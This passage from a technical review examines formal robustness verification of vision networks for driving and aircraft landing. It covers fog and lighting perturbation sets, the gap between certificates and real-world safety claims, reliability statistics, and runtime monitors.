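The fall from 76 to 4 for shear may be less serious than it looks because the limits are not angles. Each condition has its own generator, which also rescales the code for each picture, so a limit of 0.2 may mean a slight brightening in one row and a strong slant in another. Pictures also count as uncertified if time ran out.

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so each certificate inherits the generator's errors. Wu and colleagues trained their generator on changes made with adapted ImageNet-C software, whose fog is a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance. The 84 fog certificates therefore cover a network's approximation of synthetic fog, although the paper's title includes the term "real-world".

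Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, and propose that people inspect the counterexamples. If the image is a slanted but legible 7, the classifier is at fault, but if it is a smudge, the generator needs more training. Inspection can expose images that should not be in the set, but a successful proof leaves no image to inspect, so nobody would notice a real condition that the generator cannot produce. To find such omissions, the engineer must take real photographs that were not used in training and measure how close the set comes to each one.

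### Codes with a physical meaning

Several later studies replace a vehicle's camera with a generator that draws what the camera would see from a given position. Changing the generator's input code varies the picture for that position. Many of these generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce pictures that a second network, itself trained to separate generated pictures from real ones, classifies as real.

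A GAN's code is usually random noise. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that a range of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions. The noise can also make proofs harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares a GAN with a generator that has no code. The GAN's noise altered parts of the background irrelevant to control, and the verifier's ranges were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as with the other generator. But a generator without a code draws only one picture for each position, so its tighter ranges cover no change in weather or light.

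Generated images can also make it unclear which network caused a failure. In a benchmark from the 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, a GAN draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must be close to the requested distance. If it is not, the second network may have misjudged the distance, or the GAN may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

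Akinwande and colleagues replaced the noise with the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. They recorded 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives towards an obstacle, keeping the sun fixed during each drive. They then trained a small generator to reproduce each frame from the car's state and the sun's altitude. Anyone who uses this generator in a proof can state the proof's conditions in degrees.

The pictures are still approximate. On frames kept out of training, the typical pixel error was 0.118, or about 30 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, compared with 0.191 for an earlier GAN with 130 times as many parameters. The same kind of generator reached 0.032 on a simpler taxiing scene of 8×16 pixels. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, and that they have trained it only on simulated frames.

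The generator's design also limits how it can represent shadows. It uses the sun's altitude only to scale and shift whole layers of the picture, so each pixel is a quadratic function of the altitude before a final squeezing step. This suits a scene that brightens gradually as the sun climbs, but it fits a shadow's edge poorly, because a pixel changes abruptly when the edge crosses it at one particular altitude and hardly changes at other altitudes.

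### Two frames from one camera position

A simulator can also supply the altered image directly, with no generator to train. Fremont and colleagues used one to search for TaxiNet's failures, and Ghalan and colleagues used CARLA to build a set for proofs. They blended the clear frame from each position along a road with one in fog, at night or with low sun:

> x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

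Every pixel depends linearly on s, so the verifier has one unknown number to deal with, as it does for uniform brightness.

They had first tried the standard fog formula, in which the light from an object fades with distance. It reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in the road's pixels (R² = 0.848), but the network's steering reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Photographs from a public dataset did not work either, because the clear and foggy ones came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as weather.

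The fog result shows that pictures can look alike and still affect a network differently. CARLA's fog was the standard of comparison, so the result does not show that it is closer to real fog than the formula's fog is. *SynFog* notes that the fast rendering method many simulators use is less accurate for fog than tracing the paths of light.

The study covers a highway loop and an urban arterial road. For each road the team trained two steering networks, one on clear weather only and one on clear weather plus fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car travels at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controls only the steering. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side.

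To turn this distance into a steering limit, the team calculated how far a constant steering error moves the car sideways:

> y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles, Δδ is the steering error in radians and T is how long the error lasts. With T at 1.85 seconds, the tolerance is about 0.84°, the error that uses up the 0.668 metres.

The verifier then checks one position every 1.6 seconds of driving, or 133 positions on the arterial. At each one it divides the range of s into 16 sub-intervals, bounds the change in steering on each, and keeps the largest bound. With only four sub-intervals, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance, so too coarse a division can prevent a network from being certified. The verifier averages the bounds along the road and certifies the network if this average, the steering bias, is within the tolerance. The calculation takes a few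 minutes.

The team also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. For each condition, the table gives the verifier's result and, where the car stayed in its lane, its largest distance from the lane's centre.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 1.32 ft, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
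| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases. The six highway cases are a weaker test than they appear, because the team chose T to match the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane on that road. They reused the same T on the arterial, where four of six cases agree. There, the network trained on all conditions was certified for low sun, where it strayed the full 2.19 feet, but not for night, where it strayed only 1.00 foot.

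### Why a network that drove cleanly got no certificate

The two disagreements come from the size of the set. During a lap, the simulator applies one strength of fog to the whole road. The verified set allows a different strength at each of the 133 positions, so it includes fog that thickens and clears every 14 metres.

Suppose a road has only two positions. At the first, the steering error is 1.5 times the tolerance when the fog strength s is 0.3, and 0.2 times when s is 0.9. At the second, it is 0.3 times the tolerance when s is 0.3, and 1.3 times when s is 0.9. If the fog has the same strength at both positions, the average error is 0.9 or 0.75 times the tolerance, and both are acceptable. If the strength may change between the positions, the average can reach 1.4 times the tolerance.

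The arterial network trained in all conditions had a similar result. Ghalan and colleagues found sequences of strengths that gave a bias of 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, although no single strength took the bias outside the tolerance. They ran the network on these sequences, so the failures are not a result of loose bounds, and even a better verifier could not issue the certificates.

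The same calculation could cover the narrower case of fog that is uniform along the road. The verifier would average the bounds over all positions for each of the 16 sub-intervals, then take the worst of the 16 averages. Real fog is patchy, so an engineer might want something in between, such as a limit on how much the fog's strength can change from one position to the next.

### Failures at intermediate strengths

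The arterial network trained only in clear weather is the one whose bias was within the tolerance at full strength but exceeded it at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 at a strength of 0.41 in fog and 1.87 at 0.60 in low sun. On the highway, no single strength was worse than full strength in any of the six cases.

Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate failures to explain why the car left its lane in fog and low sun, but the failures cannot be the cause, because every lap was at full strength, where the bias was within the tolerance. More likely, averaging hid large, brief errors. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the bias is an average over about three and a half minutes of driving. An error ten times the tolerance at one position adds only 0.075 of the tolerance to the average over 133 positions, and errors to the left and right cancel. The team had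 tried judging each network by its worst single frame, but this rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over a few seconds at a time might avoid both problems.

The fog bias of 1.01 is also only just outside the tolerance. Shortening T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would raise the tolerance by about 1%, enough to include it. Ghalan and colleagues report that their highway results would be the same with T at about 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver. On the arterial, that value would reduce the fog bias to 0.66 and the low-sun bias to 1.23, and would bring the other network's 1.18 and 1.21 within the tolerance. Of the arterial failures found between the rendered frames, only the low-sun failure clearly remains after a reasonable change in T.

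### Is a half-strength blend a thinner fog?

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) treated the line between a clear and a foggy picture as a scale of fog before this study did. It considered a network whose accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.5% to 20% in artificial fog, and described how to repair such a network so that it classifies every point on the line correctly.

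When everything in a scene is equally far away and the fog is uniform, blending a clear image with its foggy version gives exactly the picture that a thinner fog would give. If the fog lets through a share t of an object's light, a blend of strength s lets through 1 − s(1 − t). Since t is the same for every pixel, this share is too, as it would be in a thinner uniform fog.

On a road, t falls with distance. Take a uniform fog that lets through 0.80 of the light from an object 20 metres away. At 100 metres the light crosses five times as much fog, so the share is 0.80⁵, or about 0.33. Blending this picture half and half with the clear one gives the following:

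| | Object at 20 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Light let through at full fog | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Light let through in the half blend | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Density that would produce the half blend | 0.0053 per metre | 0.0041 per metre |
| Visibility at that density | 570 m | 730 m |

No uniform fog could produce this picture, because it would need two densities. A fog that matched the blend at 20 metres would let through 0.59 at 100 metres instead of 0.66, so distant objects are too clear in the blend, and the error grows with distance. At the strength of 0.41, where the fog bias peaked, even a hill on the horizon keeps at least 59% of its contrast in the blend, whereas a real fog would hide it if it were far enough away.

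Fog that is denser near the camera than farther away could produce the blended picture. This could happen in one frame if the car is inside a thick patch, but for every frame of a lap to look like this, the patch would have to travel with the car.

These figures illustrate the problem but do not measure the error in the study. The documentation for a CARLA software library, docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, lists separate settings for fog density, distance and falloff, so the simulator's fog may not be uniform to begin with. The steering networks also receive a tight crop of the road, which probably contains less of the far distance than the full picture would.

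### Blending two positions of the sun

*RoboLight* (2026), a dataset of scenes lit by combinations of lamps, explains that light from separate sources adds up. If the pixels hold raw light values, a photograph with two lamps on is the sum of the photographs with each lamp alone. Blending a midday frame with an evening frame therefore produces a scene with two dimmed suns, where each object has two faint shadows. As s increases, one shadow fades out while the other fades in.

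A real shadow moves when its light source moves, and *LightMover* (2026), which describes software for moving the lights in a photograph, requires shadows to rotate and stretch accordingly. *Light Stage Super-Resolution* (2020) reports that blending photographs lit from different directions produces ghosting in shadows and highlights. The paper's network, trained to interpolate between the directions, produced fewer ghosts, but an engineer who used such a network in a proof would have to verify it along with the vision system.

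A proof over a blend can therefore miss a failure. For the three-pixel classifier, every blend of the sunlit and fully shaded pictures has a positive score, so the proof succeeds. But the classifier is still wrong when a moving shadow covers only pixel 1, as in the earlier shadow example.

The low-sun condition on the arterial is a milder case. The sun is so low that the terrain shades the whole road, so the blend mainly changes how deep the shade is. Raw pixel values do change linearly with the depth of a shadow, and a road under thin cloud might look like the picture at 0.60. The set contains no picture in which the edge of the terrain's shadow crosses the road. At night the simulator turns on the headlights, so a half-strength picture combines faded daylight with half-strength headlights.

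### Checking the strengths in between

The network did produce biases of 1.01 and 1.87, but on blended pictures. Nobody has driven laps in thinner fog or lighter shade, so it is unknown whether the car would leave its lane in those conditions. Ghalan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and plan such tests.

The team could answer most of this question with CARLA. Its weather settings include the fog values and the sun's direction and altitude, so the team could render each condition at intermediate levels. Ten levels of fog at 133 positions would take 1,330 frames. Running the network on these would show whether its steering fails in rendered fog as it does in the blends. Measuring the distance from each frame to the nearest blend would apply the *necessary subset* test. If a blend passed close to every rendered frame, the proofs would be much more informative about fog.

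The extra frames could also improve the set. If the engineer blends only between neighbouring fog levels, each blend adds less fog and has a smaller error. In the example above, one additional frame at half the density reduces the error at 100 metres from 0.07 to about 0.02. Moving shadows need many more frames. The shadow of a 10-metre lamp post lengthens by about 47 metres as the sun sinks from 45° to 10°. If a pixel covers half a metre of road, the engineer would need more than 90 frames to keep the shadow's tip from moving more than one pixel between frames.

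For fog, an engineer could avoid blending by using the formula. Panwar and colleagues calculated the fog from each pixel's distance, which they took from CARLA's depth camera. With those distances fixed, each pixel's value follows a smooth curve as the fog thickens, and the engineer could enclose that curve between straight lines, as Durand and colleagues did for camera movement. This would give a set of uniform fogs with visibility measured in metres. But the steering networks reacted differently to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so the engineer would first have to find out which is closer to a real camera's view.

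Pairs of real photographs could settle this question if only the weather differs between them. A moving car rarely returns to exactly the same position, but a fixed camera beside a taxiway could record the same view in clear air and in fog while an instrument next to it measured the visibility.

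## What does a guarantee over the set say about the deployed system?

A certificate covers one base image and its altered versions in the perturbation set. A safety claim covers a whole vehicle over years of use. To get from one to the other, engineers need four further arguments:

| Step | What engineers must establish |
|---|---|
| From tested images to unseen ones | The base images are a representative sample of what the camera will see |
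| From the set to the world | The set includes the conditions that occur in use and reproduces them accurately |
| From one image to a sequence | How often errors occur together |
| From the network to the vehicle | How the controller and the other sensors respond to an error |

### From tested images to unseen ones

Suppose a verifier certifies the correct answer for 970 of 1,000 base images. If the 1,000 are a random sample of the scenes the camera will capture, the engineer can estimate that 97% of future scenes would pass the same check, and can be 95% confident that at least about 96% would. This estimate is statistical, even though each of the 970 proofs is exact.

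Video frames are rarely a random sample. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) tested a runway detector on 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If haze and sun position vary mainly between flights, the test contains about nine samples of each. They never split images of one landing between the training and test sets, which prevents near-copies of training images from inflating the score but does not make the test frames independent of each other.

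The certified fraction also depends on which images the engineer counts. In the Airbus taxiing study, for example, the 958 proofs for the largest brightness shift cover 87% of the images whose analysis finished. But the team had excluded the 197 test images that the network got wrong even when they were unaltered, and a deployed system would encounter such images. Out of all 1,342 test images, the certified fraction is between 71% and 75%, depending on how many of the 48 images whose analysis did not finish could be certified.

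### From the set to the world

Let u be the fraction of operation in which the camera's image falls outside the set. An image falls outside when the engineer has omitted a condition or a combination of conditions, when a condition is more severe than the set's limit, or when the formula or simulator reproduces a condition poorly.

Taken literally, u is close to 1 for many sets, because almost no photograph matches a formula pixel for pixel. Sensor noise alone makes a hazy photograph differ from the haze formula's output. The set therefore needs a margin, such as a small norm ball around every hazy image. Adding this margin can make many proofs fail, as happened when the Airbus team added noise to brightness shifts.

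Once the set has a margin, the engineer can estimate u, the probability that an image falls outside the set, by checking recorded images against the set. If 600 independent images all fall inside, u is below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

Let c be the fraction of base images that the verifier certifies with the correct answer. Outside the set there is no guarantee, so a cautious engineer counts every answer there as wrong. Inside it, the answer can be wrong only if the base image has no certificate. The chance of an error on an image is therefore

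> P(error) ≤ u + (1 − u)(1 − c)

With u = 0.005 and c = 0.97, this comes to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.03, or about 3.5%. The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The values of u and c describe real operation, not just the test images.
- Base images are certifiable equally often whether or not the camera's image falls inside the set. If this is doubtful, the engineer can use u + (1 − c), which is also 3.5% here.
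- The deployed network computes what the verifier analysed, despite rounding.

The network may be right about an image that has no certificate, since the verifier may have run out of time or the counterexample may be an image that hardly ever occurs. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of images without a certificate and on 10% of images outside the set. The true error rate is then about 0.08%, less than a fortieth of the bound.

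A better verifier can raise c, but it cannot reduce the bound below u. Even if it certified every base image, the bound would be 0.5%. The engineer could lower it further only by widening the set or restricting where the system operates.

### From one image to a whole approach

Durand, Dubois and Moss give an illustrative requirement that a runway detector fail to detect the runway on at most one approach in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The 3.5% is a rate per image, so it is not directly comparable with this rate per approach. An approach that starts 3 nautical miles out at 120 knots lasts 90 seconds, which is 2,700 images at 30 a second. Scattered errors in 3.5% of those images might do no harm, because software that tracks the runway between frames could compensate for them. But the 3.5% could also mean that every image is wrong on 3.5% of approaches, which is 350 times the rate the requirement allows.

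An engineer can convert the error rate per image into a bound on failed approaches without knowing how the errors cluster. Suppose every approach has the same number of images and fails only if at least half of them are wrong. The failure rate per approach is then at most twice the error rate per image, so at most 7% here. To guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach this way, the bound per image would have to be 0.00005. Showing by sampling that c is high enough would take about 60,000 independent base images, all of them certified.

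Errors probably cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a system's inputs can enter a region where it fails and stay there for some time. For example, low sun ahead of an aircraft barely moves during an approach and may be in the same place for the next aircraft.

### How many failure-free approaches would be enough?

Engineers can also test the requirement directly. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁴ and approaches were independent, the chance of n approaches without a failure would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 approaches, so 30,000 approaches without a failure would support the requirement at 95% confidence. With one failure, the same confidence would require about 47,000 approaches. Durand, Dubois and Moss describe a cargo airline with a little over 400 flights a week. At that rate,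 the airline would need nearly a year and a half to complete 30,000 approaches.

Clustered failures make the record less informative. Salako and Zhao model this with two probabilities, one that a run fails and one that a run fails if the previous run did. If the second is 0.9, failures come in groups of ten on average, and the airline would need about 300,000 approaches. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao warn that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

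Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor should sometimes have less confidence in a system after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. This is probably because a record with no failures is consistent with a reliable system, but also with one that fails rarely but in long runs. A few isolated failures would be evidence against the second possibility.

### From the network to the vehicle

A wrong answer from the network does not necessarily endanger the aircraft. In the landing system that Durand, Dubois and Moss describe, the network only locates the runway and its corners. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position, tracks the corners between frames and checks for sudden jumps. The aircraft also compares the result with satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing beam.

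A second source of position helps most when its failures are independent of the camera's. If two sources each fail on one approach in 10,000 independently, both fail on one in 100 million. A second camera pointing the same way is not independent, because the same glare can blind both. If that happens on one approach in 20,000, the cameras fail together at least 5,000 times as often as independent sources would. Satellite navigation is a better second source because sunlight on a lens does not affect it.

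Small errors can also add up in the closed loop, because each output affects the next image. For this reason, Ghalan and colleagues judged steering by its average error along the road.

### Weighting errors by how often conditions occur

The bound counts every image without a certificate as an error. A reliability estimate instead uses the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into cells small enough for one correct answer to apply throughout each. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance of an error there, then

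> P(error) = the sum of Opᵢ·λᵢ over all cells

A demonstration with points in a square used 62,500 cells. The unweighted average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%, but weighting raised it to 0.49% because errors were most common where the points were densest. For handwritten digits, weighting lowered the average from 10.7% to 3.7%.

Images have far too many cells to examine, so Zhao and colleagues suggest examining the most probable ones and setting the error rate in the rest to 1, much as the bound treats everything outside the set. If the examined cells cover 99% of use, the rest add 0.01 to the estimated error rate, a hundred times the figure of 10⁻⁴. The method also needs an accurate profile, but developers often balance their datasets so that the network learns rare cases, and these datasets misrepresent how often such cases occur.

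Durand, Dubois and Moss made a weighted estimate of their runway detector's failure probability. They assigned probabilities to the aircraft's distance and glide angle, and an algorithm chose informative test points in a simulator. The estimate after 33 steps was 0.0058. They stopped the algorithm early to illustrate what to do when it misses its target. The estimate treats distance as random, but a real approach passes through every distance, so 0.0058 is closer to a rate per image than to a rate per approach.

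### Averages or worst cases?

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that a guarantee against every possible failure is neither necessary nor realistically achievable, because every practical application accepts some risk. They ask instead whether the probability of failure is low enough. A worst-case analysis can also reject a useful system because of images it will never encounter in use, as may have happened to the arterial steering network that drove cleanly in fog but got no certificate.

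Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can understate the risk at a particular airport. Suppose a landing system always fails in severe glare, which occurs on one approach in 20,000 across an airline's network. Glare then adds only 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the average failure rate, and the system can still meet a requirement of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. At an airport whose runway points towards the setting sun, the same glare might occur on one approach in 50. The failure rate there would be at least 2%, or 200 times the requirement.

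Dong and colleagues are right about sensor noise, where the worst pattern may never occur. A single average is not enough for glare, because its timing is predictable and it can affect every aircraft on the same approach. Engineers can set a limit on failures within each condition as well as overall. The system in the example would then fail the glare requirement no matter how rare glare was.

### Monitoring the camera in use

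When a condition falls outside the set, the simplest response is to avoid using the system in that condition. Durand, Dubois and Moss suggest using their detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. Farther out, the aircraft has to rely on other guidance.

Weather and glare are harder to exclude in advance, so the vehicle needs a runtime monitor, which decides during operation whether to trust the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds for runway detection:

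- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach.
- A training-distribution monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejects images with values that were extreme in training.
- A model-scope monitor compares values inside the network with those from earlier correct detections.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images. The last column is calculated from their results.

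| Monitor | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cut the share of images with an accepted wrong answer by almost half. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have cut the share with an accepted wrong answer to 12.0%. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at detecting errors. The other two check the conditions rather than the answer, so they reject many images that the network handles correctly.

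On altered images, the monitors' results depended on the condition. In the heaviest fog, the training-distribution and model-scope monitors together let through wrong answers on only 0.9% of images, but rejected right answers on 67.2%. With medium frosted-glass blur, they let through wrong answers on 27.5%. The training-distribution monitor rejected about as many of these blurred images as ordinary ones (19%), probably because the blur hardly changed the properties it measures. Dario and colleagues consider the system's availability with these monitors too low for safety-critical use.

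A landing system can also check whether its answer is geometrically possible. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite receivers use to detect faulty signals. The network locates the four runway corners and estimates its own uncertainty. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and rejects the answer if the mismatch is too large for the estimated uncertainty.

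The check clearly separated ordinary predictions from ones in which the far end of the runway was misplaced by 184 metres. The networks ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, and the best had an average error of 0.5 pixels. But the four corners give only eight coordinates, and estimating position and orientation uses six, which leaves little redundancy for detecting an error. If all the corners shift together, a wrong position may fit them perfectly, and the check would then miss the error. The team says the method needs further validation on real images.

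In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) looked for recognisable features inside the network, in response to EASA guidance on monitoring inputs, outputs and internal representations. They broke the network's internal values into 512 features and classed as content, such as runway edges, those that appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed the rest as style. A monitor using 34 features ranked an image with a runway above one without in 96% of random pairs (an AUROC of 0.96).

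This is good evidence that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but weak evidence about glare or haze, because the test compared only crops with and without the runway. About 82% of the network's corner-finding weight came from content features, but the share was 80% in a less accurate network, so it does not explain the difference in accuracy.

Monitors for driving must also be quick. The glare and fog detector in *Hidden Hazards* (2026) takes a median of 92 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 2.8 metres. This is fast enough to be useful if the detector flags the first affected frame. Late warnings are one of the concerns in the US investigation of Tesla.

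### What happens after an alarm?

A monitor reduces risk only if the vehicle can respond safely to its warning. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) suggests that a robot slow down and look again when too many pixels are unreliable. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, but it can switch to another source of guidance or climb away and try again.

For small input spaces, engineers can store the right answers in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for the networks in two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They ran the networks on every point of a grid of possible inputs and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct advice in a table called a safety net. In use, the software checks this table before it uses the network.

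The networks gave the right advice on 99.65% of inputs for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones, and the tables corrected the rest. The complete systems are therefore correct at every grid point, but the software rounds real measurements to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee does not cover the values in between.

Such a table cannot cover every image a camera might produce. The vertical system has about 36 million grid points, while there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible grey 32×32 images with 256 brightness levels. But engineers could tabulate the conditions instead of the images. For each runway, a table could list the sun positions at which verification failed, and the aircraft could ignore the camera when the sun is in one of those positions.

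### Updating the set after incidents

Field incidents reveal conditions that the engineers left out of the set. After an incident, they can identify the condition, measure its severity, add it to the set and repeat the analysis. If they retrain the network, its weights change, so all the old certificates no longer apply, including those for conditions unrelated to the incident.

Durand, Dubois and Moss recommend giving developers a general description of the failures found in certification tests, but not the failing images. Developers who had the images could train the network to pass them without fixing the underlying weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from data collected in use, and watching for sudden changes. Engineers can use the same data to update u, as long as they also check a random sample of frames that raised no alarm. Counting only the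 alarms would miss the unfamiliar images that the monitor failed to flag.

### A model statement of a guarantee

A useful statement gives enough detail for someone else to judge whether the guarantee applies to a particular flight. The output property needs a reason too. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues note that for a typical approach and camera, errors of more than two pixels may put the estimated position hundreds of metres out, so two pixels is a sensible limit for runway corners. With invented numbers, a statement for a runway camera could read:

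> We took one random frame from each of 1,000 daytime landings at 40 named airports between March 2025 and February 2026. For each image, the verifier checked whether network version 3.2 places all four runway corners within two pixels of their true positions under every combination of uniform haze, with visibility down to 5 km, and exposure between half and twice the correct value. The check also allowed each pixel to differ from the resulting image by up to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier proved the property for 970 images, found counterexamples for 12 and reached no verdict on 18. The proofs assume exact arithmetic. The guarantee does not cover glare, shadows, wet runways, patchy haze, blur, stronger noise, night or other airports. It applies to single images, and does not give a failure rate per approach or describe how the aircraft responds to an error.
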